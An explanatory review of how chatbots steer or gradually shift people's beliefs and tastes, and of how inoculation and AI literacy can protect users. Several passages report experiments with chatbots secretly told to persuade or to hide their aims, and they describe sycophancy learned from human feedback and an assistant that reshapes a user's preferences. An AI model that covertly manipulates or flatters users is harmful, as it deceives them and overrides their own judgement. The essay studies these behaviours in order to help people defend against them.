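# Psychological Inoculation and User Literacy as Defences Against AI Steering and AI Drift

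## Steering, drift and the defences a person can carry

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from text to write fluent replies. People ask them for news, shopping advice, medical explanations and company, and the replies can change what they believe and want. Companies can protect people from unwanted influence through how they train models, and governments can do so through regulation. Users can also protect themselves by learning to recognise manipulative techniques or by making a habit of checking what they are told. Researchers developed most of these user defences to counter human persuaders and online misinformation. They have only more recently asked whether the same defences work against AI systems, and the answer may depend on how the influence arises.

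*Steering* occurs when a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to influence people towards a particular belief, preference or action. *Drift* is gradual change in people's beliefs or preferences caused by using AI systems, in a direction nobody chose.

A shopping assistant instructed to push a brand is an everyday example of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built several such assistants and let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a Kindle title to keep, having secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people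 to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% did. Nearly all of the increase came from the chatbot's attempts to persuade, and placement had little effect.

Drift could occur if millions of people ask chatbots where to stay or which running shoes to buy and get much the same names each time. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) put more than 2,000 such questions to Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, phrased to suit different types of customer (budget-conscious, health-minded, keen on new technology). Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places whichever type of customer seemed to be asking, while DeepSeek was more balanced. The audit measured recommendations, not their effect on people, so it indicates how tastes might shift but doesn't show that they have.

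Speech gives a more direct measurement. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues counted words in 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. They compared each word that ChatGPT overuses with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that matched its frequency over time before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control in science and technology podcasts, an effect OpenAI presumably did not intend.

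*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found AI-favoured words rising in unscripted speech, though with no significant rise for "delve". As an alternative to the causal claim, it raised the possibility that these words were already becoming more common and chatbots only amplified the trend. Yakura and colleagues partly address this by rerunning their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. They found no acceleration in the words ChatGPT favours most, which makes a coincidence of timing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

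A fashionable verb is harmless, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to care about changes of this kind. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and their own culture through many small steps, without any AI system or human coordinating a grab for power. The paper acknowledges that culture complicates this argument because it shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI systems produce and select a growing share of culture, that culture will partly shape the preferences people use to judge it. This is an argument about what could happen, and no one has measured it.

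### Who meant it, and who noticed

Definitions of AI manipulation often combine whether anyone intended the influence with whether the person affected notices it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, which combines aim and concealment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates it into incentives (whether training rewarded influencing people), intent, covertness and harm. It defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

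Their term "intent" refers to the machine's intent. A system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A recommender that had worked out for itself how to make viewers more predictable could qualify, even if no human intended it to do so. That would still be drift, because no person or organisation chose the direction.

*Recognised influence* is influence that the person affected identifies, at the time, as an attempt or tendency to change their mind. Influence can be recognised or unrecognised, and intended or unintended, which gives four cases.

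| | The person notices | The person does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering: someone chose the direction** | A reader suspects the shopping assistant of pushing one book | A reader takes the same pitch for impartial advice |
| **Drift: nobody chose the direction** | A speaker realises that "delve" has crept in from chatbots, and drops it | A speaker picks up "delve" and "meticulous" with no idea where they came from |

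Deliberate steering goes unnoticed most of the time, at least in the bookshop. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias afterwards, and 14.6% did when the researchers told it to hide its purpose. Even these figures may be too high, because a survey after the event counts lucky guesses as noticing. On the search page, people who reported bias identified the sponsored products about as well as chance. But when people reported bias in the persuading chatbot, 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, so most of them had noticed actual steering.

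People can notice drift too. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, to 15% below its control in science and technology shows. Yakura and colleagues link the fall to public discussion of the word as a sign of AI writing. But OpenAI's newer models were also using the word less over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from people catching themselves. People may also notice that chatbots say "delve" without noticing that their own speech has changed.

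The same researchers ran a laboratory test that shows how hard a chatbot's influence may be to notice. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to say, for example, "mug" and never "cup". When players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Fifteen players noticed the pattern. By the definitions above this was steering, because the experimenters chose the words, but to a player it probably felt no different from picking up "delve" from ChatGPT.

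People can recognise an attempt to influence them and still be swayed by it, so recognition and resistance should be measured separately. Carroll and colleagues think awareness probably separates manipulation from honest persuasion. On their account, someone who is aware of the influence and assents is being persuaded, and someone who is aware and does not assent is being coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) disagrees, with the good counterexample that a guilt trip can work on a person who sees exactly what is going on. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant nudged people towards one of two products, and the nudge also influenced those who spotted it, though less than those who did not.

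### Two hard cases

Many chatbots show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. Agreement can earn high ratings, so the model learns to agree.

The developer aimed for approval and got flattery as well. A flattering model encourages users who distrust vaccines to distrust them more, and users who trust vaccines to trust them more. Nobody chose either direction, so the change in belief is drift. If a company found that flattery brought people back and increased it for that reason, it would be using the same feature to steer users to return, while their opinions continued to drift.

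Some evidence weighs against expecting that temptation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who did not know which version they were using rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, if anything, than the standard one. The paper suggests that companies may already have matched flattery to users' taste. If so, the amount of flattery is close to a design decision, though its effect on any given user's views is not.

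European law classifies the flattering model differently. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend the ban to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". One of their examples is a model that has learned to game human feedback. The ban does not cover merely incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions. There is good reason for a law concerned with harm to give little weight to intent. Intent matters more for the user's own defences, since it is easier to warn people about manipulation when someone intends it.

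Suppose a company's own data show that its travel assistant is shifting customers' tastes towards big hotel chains, and the company leaves the product unchanged. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would call this a choice, since they argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that whoever picks a recommender implicitly picks its influence on users. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could impute intention from foreseeable effects, or set intention aside and consider whether harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broadly consistent with this approach. It says that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour where the cause lies outside the system and beyond the company's control, for instance because no one could reasonably have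 foreseen it.

These arguments about blame may well be right, but foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. A better test is what the company would have done if tastes had moved the other way. If it would still have done nothing, the direction played no part in its decision, and the case is drift, though the company was negligent. If it would have rushed to correct a slide towards a competitor's hotels, it has in effect chosen the direction, and leaving the product alone is steering. Outsiders can rarely run this test because the evidence is in internal documents, so many real cases will stay undecided.

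### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

If a chatbot convinces a traveller that a hotel has a pool, the traveller can ring the hotel to check. But the chatbot might also leave the traveller with a liking for large hotels, and they can't check a preference by asking someone else.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In one version of the story, training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. The later Alice endorses what happened, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified by it. They judge by different preferences, and more facts about food would not settle which of them is right.

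In the paper's notation, θ stands for the state of mind from which a person evaluates things, and R_θ for the score that a person in that state gives to each outcome. A policy π is a rule for what the AI system does at each step. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best by the lights of every state of mind the person could come to have:

$$\nexists\,\pi \;\text{ such that for all } \theta:\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

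Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and H is the number of steps. The toy example is Bob, who now never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want to see them once converted. Most people side with the earlier Bob. But if we replace the conspiracy theories with opera and keep every number the same, many would side with the later Bob, so the mathematics does not capture whatever makes the first conversion seem wrong.

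One way round this is to pick a baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) compare the preferences people develop under a given recommender with those they would develop under one that chooses at random, and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. This helps flag possible problems, but somebody had to decide that a random feed counts as "natural", and the user may welcome a shift away from that baseline.

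People can be wrong about their own tastes. Someone who has sworn off large hotels without staying in one may be mistaken, because people often find out what they like by trying it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) assumes this in its economic model, where a consumer learns her tastes if her experiences vary enough but can stay biased if the same things always come bundled together. However, the provider decides what she tries, so a platform that shapes its users' tastes can also shape the evidence they would use to check them.

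Before learning about the sponsorship, people in the bookshop experiment whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more willing than others to swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers told them, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. It is unclear whether those who still kept it had been manipulated or were satisfied with their choice. The same problem arises with values, where more is at stake. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that were still present 14 days after a short conversation, and fact-checking cannot assess such shifts.

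### What the user can do

*Inoculation* builds people's resistance to an attack on their views by warning them of it and showing them a weakened, refuted form. When it is used against misinformation people have not yet seen, usually as a text, video or game, it is called *prebunking*. *Media literacy* is the skills and habits people use to find, check and judge information from any source. *AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the skill to decide when to rely on them. Warnings during use appear in the conversation, for example as a "Sponsored" label or an alert that the last reply used flattery.

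People carry inoculation and literacy from one chatbot to the next, but they see a warning only where someone has built one in. Warnings also vary in how well they work. Telling the book buyers that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and labelling those titles, reduced the share choosing one from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Smith and colleagues got much better results with an interface that named each manipulative tactic as it occurred. Among 488 people talking to a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, those who had the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less than those without it. In both experiments, someone had set up the chatbot to steer people, so neither tested defences against drift. On literacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence that it reduces manipulation.

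Kulveit and colleagues describe a collective counterpart, cultural "antibodies", by which they mean the wariness that societies slowly acquired towards spam, propaganda bots and addictive feeds. They worry that AI may change culture faster than such wariness can form. Training individuals is one way to help it form faster, if the training works.

Studies of that training usually report an *effect size*, written d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

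$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{untrained}}}{SD}$$

Suppose trained people score 5.3 on average on a test of spotting manipulation, untrained people score 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The difference is 0.3, so d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen trained person beats a randomly chosen untrained one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the training did nothing. With a d of 0.8, the trained person wins about 71% of the time.

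## How psychological inoculation works

A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can make antibodies before it meets the real one. In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could protect their beliefs in a similar way. Someone who has seen a weak version of an argument and understood what is wrong with it should be harder to persuade with a strong version.

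An inoculation begins with a warning that the person's belief may come under attack. The warning is meant to create *threat*, which *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes as the motivation to resist that people feel once they see that a belief is vulnerable. The person then receives the weakened dose, usually a short statement of one or two arguments that an attacker might use. A refutation immediately explains why those arguments fail, and this is mostly what makes the dose weak. Finally, the person practises counter-arguing, either by writing answers during the training or by thinking of further reasons afterwards.

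The refutation gives people answers to particular arguments. An attacker may well use arguments that the training never mentioned, and resistance to those has to come from threat and practice.

### McGuire's experiments

McGuire wanted to start with beliefs that had no defences. He assumed that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so they can be very sure of a belief but have little idea how to defend it. The clearest cases would be *cultural truisms*, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has heard them questioned. He found them in health advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. Vinson (1978) reports in *Resistance to Persuasion* that more than three-quarters of the students McGuire surveyed marked the top of a 15-point agreement scale.

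In the first experiment, which McGuire and D. Papageorgis published in 1961, students prepared a defence of a truism and faced an attack on it two days later. According to Vinson, average agreement with the truism was 12.62 without any attack and 6.64 after an attack with no preparation. After a *supportive* defence, which offers only reasons for the belief, students who faced the attack averaged 7.39, not significantly better than with no preparation. After a *refutational* defence, which states objections and answers them, they averaged a little above 10.

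In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) then tested whether a refutation also protects against arguments it does not cover. He told 168 students that they were trying out a test of analytical thinking, and had them read messages of about 600 words and underline the key clause in each paragraph. One refutational message defended yearly medical check-ups against the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. Some students then read an attack that made the same two arguments at full strength. Others read an attack that made different arguments, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment. When the defence preceded the attack, average agreement across four truisms was as follows:

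| What students read first | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both defences | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The supportive defence produced the strongest belief before an attack but gave little protection during one, a pattern known as the "paper tiger" effect. How sure students felt straight after reading was therefore a misleading measure of which defence protected them better.

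Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had answered and none against new ones. Students who read both the refutation and the supportive text resisted either attack fairly well. McGuire proposed that the refuted objections made students want reasons for their belief, which the supportive text supplied. In two earlier experiments, with gaps of two days and a week between defence and attack, refutation alone had also protected against new arguments. He suggested that people need time to find their own reasons, and that the protection would later fade along with their motivation.

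There is less evidence that people build up arguments between the inoculation and the attack. Vinson reports that in the experiment with the week-long gap, inoculated students listed somewhat more arguments against the attack than unprepared students did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how credible they found the attack. Unprepared students rated it 53.69 out of 70 on average, while those who had read a refutation of its arguments rated it 45.20. Inoculation may therefore work partly by making the attack seem less credible.

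McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack, and it worked about as well as a defence given beforehand, at least when everything happened within a single two-hour session.

Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, questioned whether people are so unprepared to argue about truisms. In a pilot study, she asked psychology students to write arguments against truisms and against more disputed statements, and they produced about as many against the truisms as against the disputed statements. This doesn't quite answer McGuire, because knowing the objections to a belief is different from knowing how to rebut them. When he and Papageorgis asked students to defend truisms in writing without an outline, about half produced one argument or none.

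McGuire doubted that all his results would hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a motive to collect reasons for their beliefs, so a supportive defence might work better for them than it did for his students. He also thought it risky to extend the findings beyond written messages that people had to read, for example to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room.

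### How large the effect is

McGuire reported too few statistics for later researchers to calculate effect sizes from his work. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, who read the attack two to seven days after the defence. In a pilot test, none of the old truisms averaged at least 13 on the 15-point scale, the minimum the researchers had set for a truism. The researchers still kept the one about the benefits of antibiotics, so that they could reuse McGuire's original texts, and added a modern one about the importance of investing in education.

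After the attack, agreement fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read a supportive defence and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. This supports McGuire, with some qualifications. On antibiotics alone, inoculated students did not do significantly better than unprepared ones, perhaps because the researchers reused arguments written 60 years earlier. Inoculated students also started with slightly lower agreement, so they finished only 0.60 points ahead of unprepared students (11.51 compared with 10.91).

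The standard summary of the wider research is *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which statistically pools the results of many studies. It left out McGuire's own experiments because of their missing statistics. Fransen and colleagues quote its results as f, a measure of effect size equal to half of d when two groups are the same size. Inoculation produced more resistance than no treatment, with an f of 0.21, or a d of about 0.42. If resistance follows a bell curve in both groups, an inoculated person would resist better than an untreated one about 62% of the time. The advantage over a supportive defence was smaller, with a d of about 0.22, and only about half of the studies had made that comparison.

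### Teaching arguments or teaching techniques

McGuire's method is *content-based*, because it prepares people for specific arguments on one topic. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a modern example in which researchers warned people that some political actors mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments refuting the misinformation before people saw it in full. A different topic would need a different text, and false claims can spread faster than anyone can write refutations.

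*Technique-based* inoculation tries to get round this by teaching people to recognise methods that many misleading messages share, such as emotional language, conspiratorial reasoning and the impersonation of experts. Someone who learns to spot a fake expert in a message about vaccines might also spot one in a message about diets. How far this training improves judgement, and whether it extends to techniques it didn't cover, are empirical questions.

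Fransen and colleagues object that technique-based training drops an essential part of McGuire's method. His treatment led people to think about why they held a belief, which strengthened the belief. Technique-based training helps people recognise that a message is manipulative, but the message can still influence people who recognise this. The objection is fair, but content-based inoculation does not help someone who meets a claim on a topic it did not cover.

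One early technique-based study is also in doubt. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker reported that exposing misleading forms of argument reduced their influence. FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists one attempt to replicate their work, a 2021 experiment on false experts in climate communication, which failed.

Either kind of inoculation can be *passive*, when people read a text or watch a video, or *active*, when they produce something themselves. In McGuire's active version, students saw a one-sentence argument against a truism and wrote their own refutation below it. In the online game *Bad News*, players act as a creator of fake news on a simulated social network and learn six manipulation techniques, earning a badge for each. The game combines warnings about fake news with weakened doses of the techniques. Its designers hope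 that using a technique makes it easier to remember and recognise. Van der Linden and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Bad News*, reported in 2020 that about a million people had played it. In a version made during the pandemic, players invent a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, spread it and read the reactions of simulated users.

### A chatbot as the teacher

A text or video is the same for everyone, whatever they already think. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tried to adapt the training to each person with a chatbot called Forty, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Forty first took the side of a misconception, then guided the user towards disproving it by building on the user's own reasons.

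The researchers analysed results from 61 people, who each took four lessons on different topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. In one lesson they talked to Forty, in another they read a supportive essay, in another they wrote refutations of four misconceptions, and in the remaining one they had no preparation. Straight after each lesson, they read a persuasive essay attacking a true claim about the topic. On a 15-point scale like McGuire's, their certainty about the claim fell by 0.5 points after talking to Forty, 1.62 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.18 after no preparation.

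The gap between Forty and no preparation was statistically significant. The gaps between Forty and the other two methods became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much each person's certainty had fallen without preparation. It is hard to see why that adjustment should matter, because each person has a single baseline, which cancels out when their scores after talking to Forty and after reading are compared. The change may come from which outliers the researchers removed. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between topics as well as people, none of the three methods was significantly better than no preparation. Participants found the chatbot about as engaging as the other methods, but it is still unclear whether it protects them better.

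In this experiment, the AI system was the teacher and the attack came from an ordinary essay, so the results cannot show whether inoculation protects people from a persuasive chatbot. Forty also steered its users, though benignly, because its makers chose which beliefs it would strengthen. Anyone who learns from such a chatbot has to trust whoever wrote its instructions.

### An inoculation against flattery

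*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes using inoculation against the failings of AI systems themselves, including sycophancy, and presents the idea as untested. A short inoculation against a flattering chatbot might read like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Warning | Chatbots often praise people's plans more than the plans deserve. You may expect to notice, but praise for your own idea is easy to mistake for a fair assessment. |
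| Weakened dose | Suppose you tell a chatbot that you want to spend your savings on opening a café. It might reply that this is a bold, inspiring plan and that your passion will set you apart. |
| Refutation | That reply leaves out rent, customers and how long your savings would last. It would suit a bookshop or a gym equally well. Plenty of people who open cafés are passionate about them, so passion won't set you apart. Chatbots learn partly from users' ratings, and agreement can earn high ratings, so the praise tells you little about the plan. |
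| Practice | Think of a plan of your own. Write the most flattering reply a chatbot could give, then write two questions about the plan that the reply fails to answer. |

This inoculation is mainly technique-based, because the lesson about empty praise applies to any plan. The reader takes in the first three parts passively, then produces the flattery in the practice, an approach borrowed from *Bad News*.

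Komissarov points out that a flattering chatbot is not deliberately manipulating anyone. The warning can therefore describe only a tendency, and may create less threat than a warning about a dishonest opponent would. Komissarov also notes that this training teaches the skill of knowing when to trust a chatbot, whereas McGuire's protected existing beliefs. The would-be café owner, for example, may have no settled opinion of the plan to defend.

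Komissarov doubts that a text like this would be enough, and argues that learners need to experience an AI system's failures for themselves, with real consequences. On this view, telling students only that chatbots make things up is like giving them one of McGuire's weak supportive defences. That may be true of a bare warning, but McGuire's experiments do not show that reading is too weak, because his successful refutational defence was a short text that students needed only five minutes to read.

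### What the method takes as given

Inoculation relies on three assumptions, which researchers can test separately for steering and for drift.

- **Someone can describe the attack in advance.** The author of a warning and a weakened dose has to know roughly which arguments or techniques people will meet.
- **The influence has a recognisable form.** People have to connect what they meet later with what they saw in training, whether that was an objection to medical check-ups or a piece of empty praise.
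- **The person has a view they want to keep.** McGuire's students already believed in brushing their teeth. Van der Linden and colleagues write that conventional inoculation needs the desired view to be in place already, although a newer "therapeutic" form is meant for people whom misinformation has already reached.

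## What media literacy and AI literacy teach

Inoculation prepares people for an attack, while media literacy and AI literacy prepare them for everyday reading, where many of the errors are accidental. A reader can look up who runs a website in the same way whether it belongs to a propaganda outfit or a careless hobbyist. A traveller can check a chatbot's train times without knowing why they might be wrong.

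Literacy teaching therefore has fewer prerequisites than inoculation. Nobody has to predict the arguments or tricks that people will meet, and learners don't need an existing view to protect. In principle this suits drift, where there is no attacker to warn people about. The disadvantage is that general advice leaves more work to learners, who have to remember it and apply it to each new case.

Prebunking and media literacy training overlap in practice. *Prebunking for Democracy* (Foos and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a large British trial, has "prebunking" in its title but describes its intervention as media literacy training. It counts both accidental and deliberate falsehoods as misinformation, because people who see false content usually don't know the intent behind it. That is a good reason to teach some checks that work regardless of intent.

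### Leaving the page to check it

*Lateral reading* means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source. Researchers developed lessons in it after watching how professional fact-checkers work. Suppose a reader finds an article by the "Centre for Sweetener Science" arguing that a sugar substitute is harmless. Lateral reading would go roughly like this:

1. Before reading closely, find out who published the article.
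2. Open a new tab and search for the centre's name, leaving its arguments aside for now.
3. Skim several results from different publishers, including any Wikipedia entry, to learn who funds the centre and what reputation it has.
4. Return to the article with this in mind, or drop it and look for a better source.

If the reader finds that a sweetener manufacturer funds the centre, they have learned something that even a careful reading of the article might never have revealed.

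The procedure needs some adapting for chatbots, because a reply may blend many sources and name none of them. Users can ask for sources and look them up, or search for a single claim elsewhere. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check. In the audit by Rienecker and colleagues, Gemini and GPT both favoured American brands, so each might have confirmed the other's recommendation. Leaving the checking to AI may also weaken the user's own judgement. MIT News reports a finding that people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without its help.

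*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany to training or a control group. One training group learned lateral reading, to help them tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search online for a specific claim and judge its credibility, while the control group learned neither skill.

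Both lessons made people slightly better at telling good information from bad, but some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups also seemed to search for more information. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while claim searching raised trust in trustworthy ones. Two weeks later, neither group did detectably better than the control group, which had also improved.

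These modest results are probably a better guide to what a public campaign could achieve than results from motivated students would be. Claim searching is the easier of the two to use on a chatbot's reply, so it is encouraging that it did not make people distrust everything.

### What an AI literacy course covers

Media literacy lessons teach people to ask who is behind a piece of information, and AI literacy lessons also teach them to ask how a machine produced it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) summarises two often-cited frameworks. Long and Magerko's framework (2020) covers understanding how AI works, evaluating it critically, and communicating and collaborating with it. Ng and colleagues (2021) divide the subject into knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethical issues.

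A short lesson may be a page or two of text. The one in Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It also included screenshots of made-up answers from ChatGPT and tips on writing prompts and using the answers wisely.

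Komissarov, whose proposal to inoculate people against AI's failings appears in the previous section, builds a longer course around eight learning outcomes. They include giving a chatbot proper context, spotting invented facts, understanding roughly how models work, and recognising tasks that AI should not do. The course's foundation is *trust calibration*, deciding for each output whether to accept it, verify it or take it to a human expert. Students practise by sorting tasks by traffic-light colour. A birthday poem is green, because little depends on it, and a clause in a legal contract is red.

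The course borrows from inoculation by exposing students to AI's failures in stages, starting with creative tasks where mistakes matter little. Komissarov expects students to move from enthusiasm to disillusionment, and then to a more discriminating trust. One student asked a chatbot about the statistical method for a project, and the chatbot praised it lavishly. A classmate then immediately spotted a fundamental error. After that, the student always asked the chatbot what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

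The course behind the anecdote did not test the idea. It had 57 students and no control group, and its teacher already had the theory in mind when looking back on it. Komissarov also thinks that understanding how models work may stop people from treating them as authorities or friends, but knows of no direct evidence for this.

### Are people who know more about AI harder to influence?

*Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, provides some indirect evidence. They found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. The paper suggests that companies might benefit from marketing AI to these people and preserving its aura of magic, so not everyone has an interest in spreading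 AI literacy.

Being keen to use AI is different from believing what it says, and a keen user might check every answer. Keenness could still matter for drift, because chatbots have more chances to shape the tastes of people who use them more.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how biased chatbots influence people's political opinions and decisions. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that had secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, people learned about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. The biased chatbots changed people's answers in both tasks, even when the bias went against the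 person's own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

The researchers also asked people whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. They report that among Democrats, those who said they knew more were less affected by the bias on topics that conservatives tend to support. Two results in the budget task were in the same direction but did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. This evidence is weak because there were 12 combinations of party with type of topic or budget area, and chance alone would produce about one result as strong as the two from the budget task.

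It is also unclear whether the main result shows resistance. The paper describes adding knowledge to the statistical model as a control variable. Unless the model also let the effect of the chatbot's bias vary with knowledge, the result would mean only that knowledgeable Democrats moved in a more liberal direction whichever chatbot they used.

Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. People who say they know a lot about AI may also be better educated or surer of their political views, and either could make them harder to persuade. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the finding as a hypothesis to test. They found no sign that noticing a chatbot's bias protected people from it. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

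Knowing more about AI may even bring false confidence, and people who feel expert may see less need to check its answers. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which some 500 people, half of them using ChatGPT, worked on reasoning questions from an American law school admission test. Most ChatGPT users rarely prompted it more than once per question. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance by more than novices did.

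### What happens when researchers teach it

Experiments can test whether AI literacy causes an effect by teaching it to some people and not others. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave about half of 274 American adults a 15-minute tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that would earn a higher reward. The rest watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended "featured" hotels.

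The odds of the chatbot succeeding were 42% lower among people who had taken the tutorial. The chatbot that was after money persuaded 32.4% of the people who had only watched the video. If the same reduction in odds applied there, the tutorial would have lowered this to about 22%. The 42% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 66% reduction to almost none. The participants also knew they would not lose real money.

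The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade, so the tutorial may have worked some other way. It included examples of manipulation and had people produce persuasive messages about losing weight, much as players of *Bad News* produce fake news. These parts resemble active inoculation, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of learning how models work.

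*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning, shown to people just before they discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The warning explained that language models make unintended mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced attitude change by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further benefit. The paper calls the warning AI literacy, though it also closely resembles the first step of an inoculation.

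Both experiments involved steering, whereas Puppart and Aru studied ordinary mistakes that nobody had told the chatbot to make. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read either their full text on ChatGPT or only its general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but with so few students that difference could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference.

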